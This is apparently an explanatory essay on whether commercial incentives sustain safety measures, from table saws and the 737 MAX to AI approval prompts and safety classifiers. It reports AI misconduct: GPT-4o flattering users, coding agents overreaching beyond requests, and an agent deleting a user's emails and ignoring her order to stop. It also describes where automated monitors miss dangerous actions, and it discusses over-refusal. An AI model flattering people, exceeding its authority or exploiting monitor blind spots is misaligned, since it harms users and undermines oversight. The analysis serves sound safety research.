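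SawStop had developed the safeguard for commercial reasons, but its patents made it harder to require one. In 2017 the company won an order that kept a competing saw from Bosch out of the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, later objected that the proposed rule would force manufacturers to use one company's patented technology. To address this concern, SawStop had agreed in February 2024 to share one remaining key patent if the rule went through, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. By then some of its patents had expired, and the manufacturers Altendorf and Felder were selling saws that detect hands in other ways. It is less clear whether their technology would suit a cheap saw for home use.

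### The plane that was supposed to need no simulator

The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case for the commercial view because commercial interest helped to make the aircraft dangerous. This happened even though investigators usually establish what caused a crash, and few companies have more to lose from one than an aircraft manufacturer.

Airlines save money if pilots can move to a new model without training in a flight simulator. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX identifies "Level B" training, which pilots can complete without a simulator, as a design objective. A 2011 contract quoted by AirInsight committed Boeing to cutting the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if regulators required simulator training. That contract alone could have cost Boeing up to $400 million, according to CBS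 News.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down, so that the plane would feel like its predecessor. MCAS relied on a single sensor. During development in 2016, one engineer saw a pilot struggling in a simulator and asked about repeated MCAS activations. Another employee questioned the use of only one sensor. The House investigators concluded that Boeing had dismissed such questions or failed to look into them properly.

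Boeing's wish to avoid retraining pilots also influenced what it told others. According to the House report, the company tried not to present MCAS as a new function because doing so could have led to closer scrutiny and a simulator requirement. Hours after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a redesign of MCAS, Boeing received the agency's permission to remove mentions of the software from the flight crew manual. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* adds that Boeing had learned pilots might be slow to diagnose a malfunction but did not change the design or the training.

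A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a failed sensor had triggered MCAS. Regulators around the world grounded the plane, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated its losses at more than $18 billion. That month, Boeing agreed to support simulator training for pilots before they flew the MAX again, as reported in Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

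Avoiding a $400 million payment was a bad bet if it raised the chance of an $18 billion loss by more than about 2 percentage points. A far-sighted company with accurate information would probably have paid for the training and a second sensor. But the employees who raised doubts did not get the design changed. The airlines could not weigh a danger they had not heard about, but they could easily compare training costs, so Boeing competed on those.

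### When the first to finish takes the prize

Boeing was also in a hurry, because Airbus was already selling a more efficient competitor. Haste can undermine safety even if every company understands the danger, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed with a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model rests on these assumptions:

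- Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than taking risks.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
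- If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each then settles on the level at which it could not do better by changing s alone, which is

s = μ / (e·n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1.5, s is 0.75, so there is a 25 percent chance of disaster. To see why neither team moves, imagine that one lowers its safety from 75 to 74 percent. Its chance of winning rises by 0.67 percentage points, and a win is worth 0.75, so it gains 0.5 points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 1-point risk of disaster, which costs it 0.5 points. The gain and the loss cancel out.

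Applying Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to the same values gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about how safe its own AI would be. But if each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can make the outcome safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut its precautions.

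Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a close competitor must also take risks to stay ahead. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the danger. In the example with two teams that lack this knowledge, halving enmity removes the risk entirely, since the losing team can still benefit from its competitor's success.

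An experiment gives some support to the idea that weaker competitors take more risks, although its participants were playing a game and had no real company at stake. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

The finding about knowledge depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, they race. If it is high enough, an endless race cannot be an equilibrium but slowing down together can, even though each firm cares only about its own profits. In between, either outcome is possible. In this model, secrecy makes restraint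 harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before the other responds.

The race to the top looks weaker in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In his model, when one lab slows down, its competitors only partly follow, so it achieves much less than a rule for every lab would. With three labs, the most dangerous stage of development lasts 18 months in a race and 69 months under a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan also holds safety spending fixed and studies only speed, so the model leaves out the possibility that customers reward a safer product.

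### When competitors cooperate

Askell and colleagues asked what would make it rational for a company to develop AI responsibly when it expects others to do likewise. They identified five factors:

1. It is confident that the others will cooperate.
2. It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
3. It loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
4. It gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
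5. It loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

In the earlier example of two firms, trust doesn't help, because each earns more by dropping the safeguard whatever the other does. But suppose customers leave a firm that drops it alone, so that the firm earns $7 million instead of $10 million, the same as when both drop it. A firm that keeps the safeguard earns $8 million if the other keeps it too and $5 million if not, so keeping it pays as long as the firm thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The risk of losing customers is therefore not enough by itself to make the firms keep the safeguard, but it gives them a reason to build trust.

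How much a company gains by cheating also depends on the value of being first. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants to a market can often copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. If the same is true of AI, developers have less reason to cut corners. The danger is greatest if progress comes in sudden leaps, because one company could then gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts could react.

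Industries sometimes organize cooperation themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear companies inspect plants and share good practice. Most observers consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is that the institute has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the program and impose penalties.

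## Whether people go on checking what they are asked to approve

A regulator can require a person to approve every risky action, and an inspector can confirm that the person signed, but neither can easily tell whether the person read the request first. Pessimists expect people to pay less attention as harmless requests pile up, whatever the rules require. Designers think people will keep reading requests that are rare, clear and usually worth the interruption. Companies have a reason to remove requests that annoy their customers, including some that protect those customers.

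The share of requests people approve doesn't settle whether they are checking them. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and ten of the requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of the requests and misses none of the dangerous ones, while someone who never looks approves 100 percent and misses all ten. Measuring how many dangerous requests people miss requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and researchers seldom know this in everyday use.

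### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn that the drug interacts badly with another the patient takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of these alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. A smaller published analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90 percent. Override rates stayed high even where hospitals had adjusted their systems to produce far fewer alerts.

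Many overrides are correct. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may plan to watch for side effects. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 alerts over three years at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians accepted 40 percent of the alerts. Reviewers checked 496 of the overrides and judged 68.2 percent appropriate. The others put patients at risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

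By these figures, clinicians overrode 600 of every 1,000 alerts, about 190 of them wrongly. If they were right to accept the other 400, about 590 alerts deserved action and clinicians missed roughly a third of those. The 60 percent override rate overstates how much danger they ignored, but missing a third of the alerts that deserved action is still a poor result. The reviewers sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the miss rate for the whole group may be lower.

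Alerts can help even when doctors dismiss most of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites research linking decision-support software to up to 81 percent fewer medication errors among hospital patients. It also cites override rates above 90 percent. It is much less clear how often a wrong override injures someone, because only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured what happened to patients.

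Whether attention declines matters most for durability. In one five-year record of drug-allergy alerts, the share that doctors overrode rose from about half to about three-quarters. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites a finding that clinicians' acceptance falls by about 30 percent with each further alert during a patient's visit. At that rate, a doctor who accepts half of all first alerts would accept only 17 percent of fourth ones. Fatigue may not fully explain this decline, since patients who set off many alerts tend to take many drugs, and their doctors have often seen the same warnings before. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that researchers have no agreed way to measure alert fatigue.

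### Browser warnings

Web browsers provide better evidence for the designers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people who were browsing as usual, and had agreed to share data with the browser makers, responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

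| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site spreads malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six kinds of warning. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas many certificate warnings were false alarms of the kind Herley described. People were more likely to heed the more accurate kinds of warning, as he would have predicted.

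The design of the warnings explains only part of the gap between the two browsers on certificates. When certain important sites, such as PayPal, had a faulty certificate, Chrome refused to open them, so its users had no chance to heed a warning there. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would therefore click through 50 percent of the warnings in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome, despite behaving the same way in both.

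Making a warning harder to dismiss did not seem to help. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users went ahead more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once whether to proceed, and then click as many times as they need to.

The study also found signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56 percent of these warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8 percent of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6 percent, and users clicked through those warnings 57.4 percent of the time and took longer to decide. Surprise may also explain some of the difference, because a site with an expired certificate worked normally before.

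Even so, these users had few warnings to tire of. Chrome installations that showed any certificate warnings averaged fewer than four in about five weeks. The study is good evidence that people pay attention to rare, accurate warnings, but an AI agent can ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. In manual mode, it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or connect to a network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rise may mean that people became less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, and the two figures may cover different kinds of users.

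Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click by reflex, noting that when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. But people may reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, while a routine command gives them little to object to. The comparison is therefore better evidence that users read plans than that they don't read commands.

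The settings users choose are more revealing, because switching off a check means approving requests that nobody has seen yet. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run at least some shell commands (text commands to the computer's operating system) without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program, for example, lets it do almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

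Some of these users were being sensible, since a person who runs the agent in a sandbox, which limits the damage, has less need to approve each step. But a rule written to get through one tedious job stays in force for the next, much as workers in German factories bypassed guards for a single task and then left them bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links these habits to actual problems. Of 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, 105 involved a weakness in the user's review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not include enough information for the user to decide, and a few reports involved both. The reports cover only problems, so they don't show how often such sessions end well. They do show that even an attentive user may be unable to judge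 a prompt. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

Designers would blame the prompts as well as the users who approve them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little. Richer displays exist, such as a view of a file before and after an edit or an outline of the whole plan, but products rarely use them for individual commands.

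### The test with 1,053 people

In 2026 Anthropic tried to measure the miss rate directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a practice environment and approved or rejected its requests. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action in place of the user.

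The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of them blocked, from which the other outcomes follow:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

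Keeping human approval alongside the check would have raised the share of commands blocked in this test only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers blocked just 5.2 percent of the commands that the check allowed. They blocked 14.6 percent of those it also blocked, so the commands that got past the software were apparently harder for people to recognize too. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better than these testers, who had to answer every prompt.

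The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's performance stayed flat. This is a clear case of approval fatigue, unless the testers who reached 50 prompts were less careful to begin with.

But fatigue within a session accounts for little of the failure. If every tester had stayed as alert as at the start, they would have blocked about 17 percent of the commands instead of 13.6 percent. Most of them were not checking properly even when fresh, so shorter sessions would not have fixed the problem. They may have brought the habit of not checking from earlier work, or seen no reason to check.

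### How far to trust the result

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it sells Claude Code and published these figures in the announcement that the automated check would become the default for most of its customers. The test's design also made it easy for people to do badly.

For a tester, the right-hand side of the inequality c < p·h + q·f was almost zero. Testers would lose nothing if a practice project was ruined, so h was close to zero, and nobody had mentioned a penalty for approving the wrong thing. Even a small burden c therefore made careful reading a waste of time. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they did not know what the evaluation was about.

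Earlier research on browser warnings shows that people can be more careful when they have a personal stake. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 laboratory study in which 53 percent of all participants clicked through a certificate warning on a bank's website. Among those using their own bank passwords, only 36 percent did. In a later experiment, 46 percent of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers probably had similar reasons. Even if people working on their own projects were three times as alert, they would catch only about 41 percent of the dangerous commands, less than half the share the automated check caught.

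The 89 percent means little without the false alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent and been useless. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.4 percent in an earlier test on its employees' ordinary work. The commands in the tester study were also chosen to be clearly dangerous. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, an earlier version of the check missed 17 percent. Anthropic conceded at the time that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression". It argues for the check on the grounds that few people review that carefully.

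Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the automated check. These users were doing their own work, which answers the main objection to the tester study. But they chose whether to use manual approval or the automated check, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in general.

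### When people do catch bad requests

People did much better in an independent experiment. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of errands such as email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things.

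The group with standing rules did worst, stopping 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Yan's counts imply that people judging each action stopped about 60 percent of the overreach, automated review about 54 percent, and standing rules about 40 percent. People did at least as well as automated review, though the gap between them is too small to be meaningful in an experiment of this size.

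Several things may explain why Yan's participants caught 60 percent and Anthropic's testers 14 percent. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were bad, so participants soon learned that checking was worthwhile. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session, which is closer to real use. Yan's participants had also practiced on examples, and they answered at most 18 prompts. Both results would make sense if people can review well for a short time when they expect trouble, but not all day when they expect none.

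People in Yan's third group wrote standing rules that cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, yet they let more overreach through. Fewer interruptions did not make them more careful, which is a problem for the simplest account of approval fatigue. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 bad actions that got past this group, participants approved 133 when prompted. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected already, a form of risk compensation, though the experiment did not test this.

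Telling an agent to ask for approval also gives no protection if the software doesn't enforce it. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to.

### Saving attention for the risky requests

Many software developers say they don't read AI agents' permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents at work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of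 a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

But 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to change or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. They also rule out some requests altogether. For example, 56.1 percent would never give an agent full administrator rights over their computer.

If people really skimmed the harmless requests and stopped at the dangerous ones, a low rejection rate would be no cause for alarm. Anthropic's testers did not do this, even though the planted commands were supposed to be obvious. They may have cared too little about the practice project, or developers may overestimate how well they notice danger while skimming. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more of them had grown careless than admitted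 it.

Some companies have tried to have people review only the requests that need it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who built a filter that approved the routine 90 percent of an agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a colleague. He dropped it when Anthropic released its automated check, which he now uses for all his coding. He still reviews the agent's comments on other people's work before they go out. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to verifying each action by hand when the agent works on live systems. Vorwerck was writing for Anthropic about satisfied customers, so these engineers may be more careful than most.

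These engineers keep the human check for work where a mistake would cause serious trouble for them or their colleagues, and where they can tell beforehand that the risk is high. This is much less work than approving everything, and people seem more likely to keep doing it. It also leaves the user to decide when to look. According to Anthropic's documentation in late November 2026, Claude Code's interactive sessions on every plan normally start with the automated check, though they still start in manual mode for organizations with a special setup for American health-privacy law. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes, but most users now have to remember to switch it on, whereas before August the software stopped and asked them.

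## Whether AI safeguards can be made cheap enough to keep

Claude Code's automated check interrupts users far less than approving each action by hand. Other AI safeguards may also last longer if engineers can make them less of a burden. The safety tax on AI has five main parts:

| Part | Example | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A second model checks every answer | Whoever pays for the computing |
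| Delay | An answer arrives later, or a whole model does | Users, or the developer waiting to sell |
| Refusal of harmless requests | A student gets no answer to a chemistry question | Users |
| Lost capability | A model won't search software for security flaws | Users with a good reason to ask |
| Lost users | Customers move to a less restricted model | The developer |

The last part is mostly a result of the others, so adding up all five would count some costs twice.

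AI researchers usually call this the alignment tax, an idea that the researcher Paul Christiano popularized. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, he distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. Companies and governments can accept the tax and hold a system back until it is safe, or researchers can reduce the tax until developers have little reason not to accept it.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is any drop in the model's performance, a development tax is the money and labor spent making it safer, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. He proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing a safer model needs to match the original. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing, a tax of 100 percent.

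Leike thought that even 10 percent might be too much in a competitive market. Businesses that build products on a company's model can easily switch to another, so a company that charges slightly more could lose many of them in the long run. But the tax can be negative. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on human feedback to follow instructions. Leike guessed that this training cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing the original GPT-3. On average, people clearly preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Leike cautioned that this comparison left out content restrictions, which might put some customers off.

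### A quick look and a slow one

Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, keeps its cost down partly by skipping most routine work. The agent can read and search files unchecked because neither changes anything. It can also make unchecked edits in the user's project folder, where the user can review them later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to a classifier.

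The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a bare yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Only if the answer is to block does it examine the action again, this time reasoning step by step. Both stages read almost the same text, so the second can reuse most of the computing from the first. Anthropic published the error rates for the quick look alone and for the two together:

| What Anthropic tested | Quick look alone | Both stages |
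|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that overreached | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow look can only release actions that the quick look has blocked, so it reduces false alarms but can't catch a dangerous action that the quick look missed. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At the rates for real actions, the quick look alone would block about 850 harmless actions and nine dangerous ones. Adding the slow look would cut the false alarms to 40 but let through about one more dangerous action. If each false alarm wastes a minute, the slow look saves more than 13 hours of work, which is worthwhile unless the extra missed action does more harm than losing those hours would.

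A strict check can also protect people less than a lenient one if it annoys them into switching it off. The strict version (the quick look alone) stops 93.4 percent of overreaching actions, compared with 83 percent for the lenient version (both stages). If everybody keeps the lenient version on, the strict one stops more only if at least 89 percent of users keep it on. That is a lot to expect when users were already starting a quarter of their interactive sessions with no permission checks. These percentages are rough. The lenient version missed nine of 52 actions, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

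In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Another version, which was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages, missed the fewest dangers but blocked actions users had clearly requested.

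Giving the classifier more information worked better. After the British company Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic let the classifier see details such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Anthropic did not report how the change affected false alarms.

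Anthropic also made false alarms less disruptive. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The agent goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Who pays for the check

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the feature might slightly increase cost and waiting time. In August 2026, a week before making auto mode the default on several plans, Anthropic stopped charging users of those plans for the extra computing. It said it intended to do the same for large organizations and for customers who use Claude through cloud companies.

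This removed one reason to switch the check off, but Anthropic now pays for the computing instead of users, and it could come under pressure to economize on a check that runs many times in every session. For now it has a commercial reason to keep paying. Among business customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it complete about 25 percent more code changes than those who don't, although they may have been more productive anyway. If the gain is real, users get more done with auto mode than they would by approving every action by hand. Compared with having no check at all, delays and false alarms still slow them slightly.

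Auto mode also suspends users' broadest standing rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), other programs that run Claude Code automatically still start it in manual mode, so the classifier does not cover those runs by default.

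### Checking every conversation for weapons

Anthropic also uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers monitor all conversations, nearly all of which have nothing to do with weapons. Almost every customer therefore bears some of the burden and sees no benefit.

An early prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused about 44 percent of the traffic on the company's chatbot site, far too much for a commercial product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a better version covering chemical weapons. It added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of conversations refused. Anthropic said the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. The rise was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which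 was too small to measure the change precisely.

Sharma and colleagues considered these costs low enough for practical use. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the same people, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the costs had made the earlier system less practical to deploy. That system required 23.7 percent more computing, more than twice the increase that Leike, a co-author of both papers, had earlier suggested might drive customers away.

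The new system also saves the expensive check for suspicious cases, but its first stage is even cheaper than auto mode's. While the main model writes an answer, a simple calculation called a probe reads the signals inside it. Since the model produces those signals anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, counting the computing cost of the older type as 100:

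| Design | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older type, which checks requests and answers separately | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the older type adds 23.7 percent, the last design adds less than 1 percent, consistent with Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent. This reduction does not seem to have weakened the protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the last design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older type.

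Refusals have fallen less than the headline figures suggest. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but the earlier classifiers had different instructions and Anthropic measured their effect on a small sample. In the 2026 comparison, the older type had a refusal rate of 0.073 percent, so the new system reduced refusals by about a third. The two middle designs refused even less, but Anthropic accepted a few more refusals from the last design because it used an eighth of the computation of the next most efficient one.

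An average of one refusal in 2,000 can also mean that a few people are refused far more often. If all the refusals fell on the 1 percent of requests that dealt with chemistry or biology, one in 20 of those would be refused. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Some refusals will be correct, so the rate of unjustified ones may be lower.

All these figures come from Anthropic and cover only the classifiers, not what the model itself has learned to refuse. Anthropic got the 0.05 percent figure by running the new system in the background for a month and recording what it would have blocked. This measures how often the system would refuse people, but not how many of them would tolerate being refused.

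### The model that flattered its users

Cheaper computing doesn't help when a safeguard makes the product less appealing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and it also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In part of its training, a chatbot writes responses, and the developer scores them on several measures, such as correctness and safety. The training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

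The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and most users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery to weigh against the good results, so it went ahead despite their doubts and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

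Four employees told the New York Times that people in the trial had also been more likely to come back to the chatbot every day (Hill and Valentino-DeVries 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The investigation reports that the restored version was also too flattering, but OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than the one before. Public ridicule thus got rid of the worst version within days, but a milder one remained the default.

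Experiments suggest why companies find it hard to give up flattery in their chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Some used a version that took their side, and others used one that agreed less readily. People who used the flattering version rated its answers about 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced they were right and about 10 percent less willing to make amends.

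A user who chooses the franker chatbot gives up something pleasant, so c is high in the inequality c < p·h + q·f. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who has no say in which chatbot the user picks. In a second experiment, with 804 people and invented conflicts, flattery had similar effects whether the answers sounded human or machine-like. A company might therefore be able to remove the flattery and keep the friendly tone, if users would accept that.

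OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a less flattering default model. Outside experts found it better at recognizing mental health problems, but some users said it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. In September, OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive conversations to models designed to handle them more carefully. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system after "strong reactions" from users (Willison, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley told employees in October that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

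According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI took the preference for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also lets users choose how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. OpenAI therefore has a continuing commercial reason to move back toward what people liked about GPT-4o. The newer models are not necessarily less safe, since warmth is not the same as flattery.

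### Whether users leave for something less restricted

Developers often worry that strict safeguards will drive customers to competitors. Leike gave the example of DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. He noted that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

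The later cases include complaints, but they don't show how many people switched products because of a safeguard. A small group of GPT-4o's admirers begged OpenAI to keep the model, which suggests that they wanted to stay. Claude Code users who turn off permission checks are still using it. Users may often pressure the company or change a setting before they go to the trouble of switching.

Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave out the filters that a company would apply on its servers. Most customers have no reason to switch to such a model to avoid a classifier that adds 1 percent to computing costs. But a biologist whose questions the classifier keeps blocking has a strong reason to switch, and so does a person with bad intentions. Making the classifier cheaper to run would not affect either person's reason.

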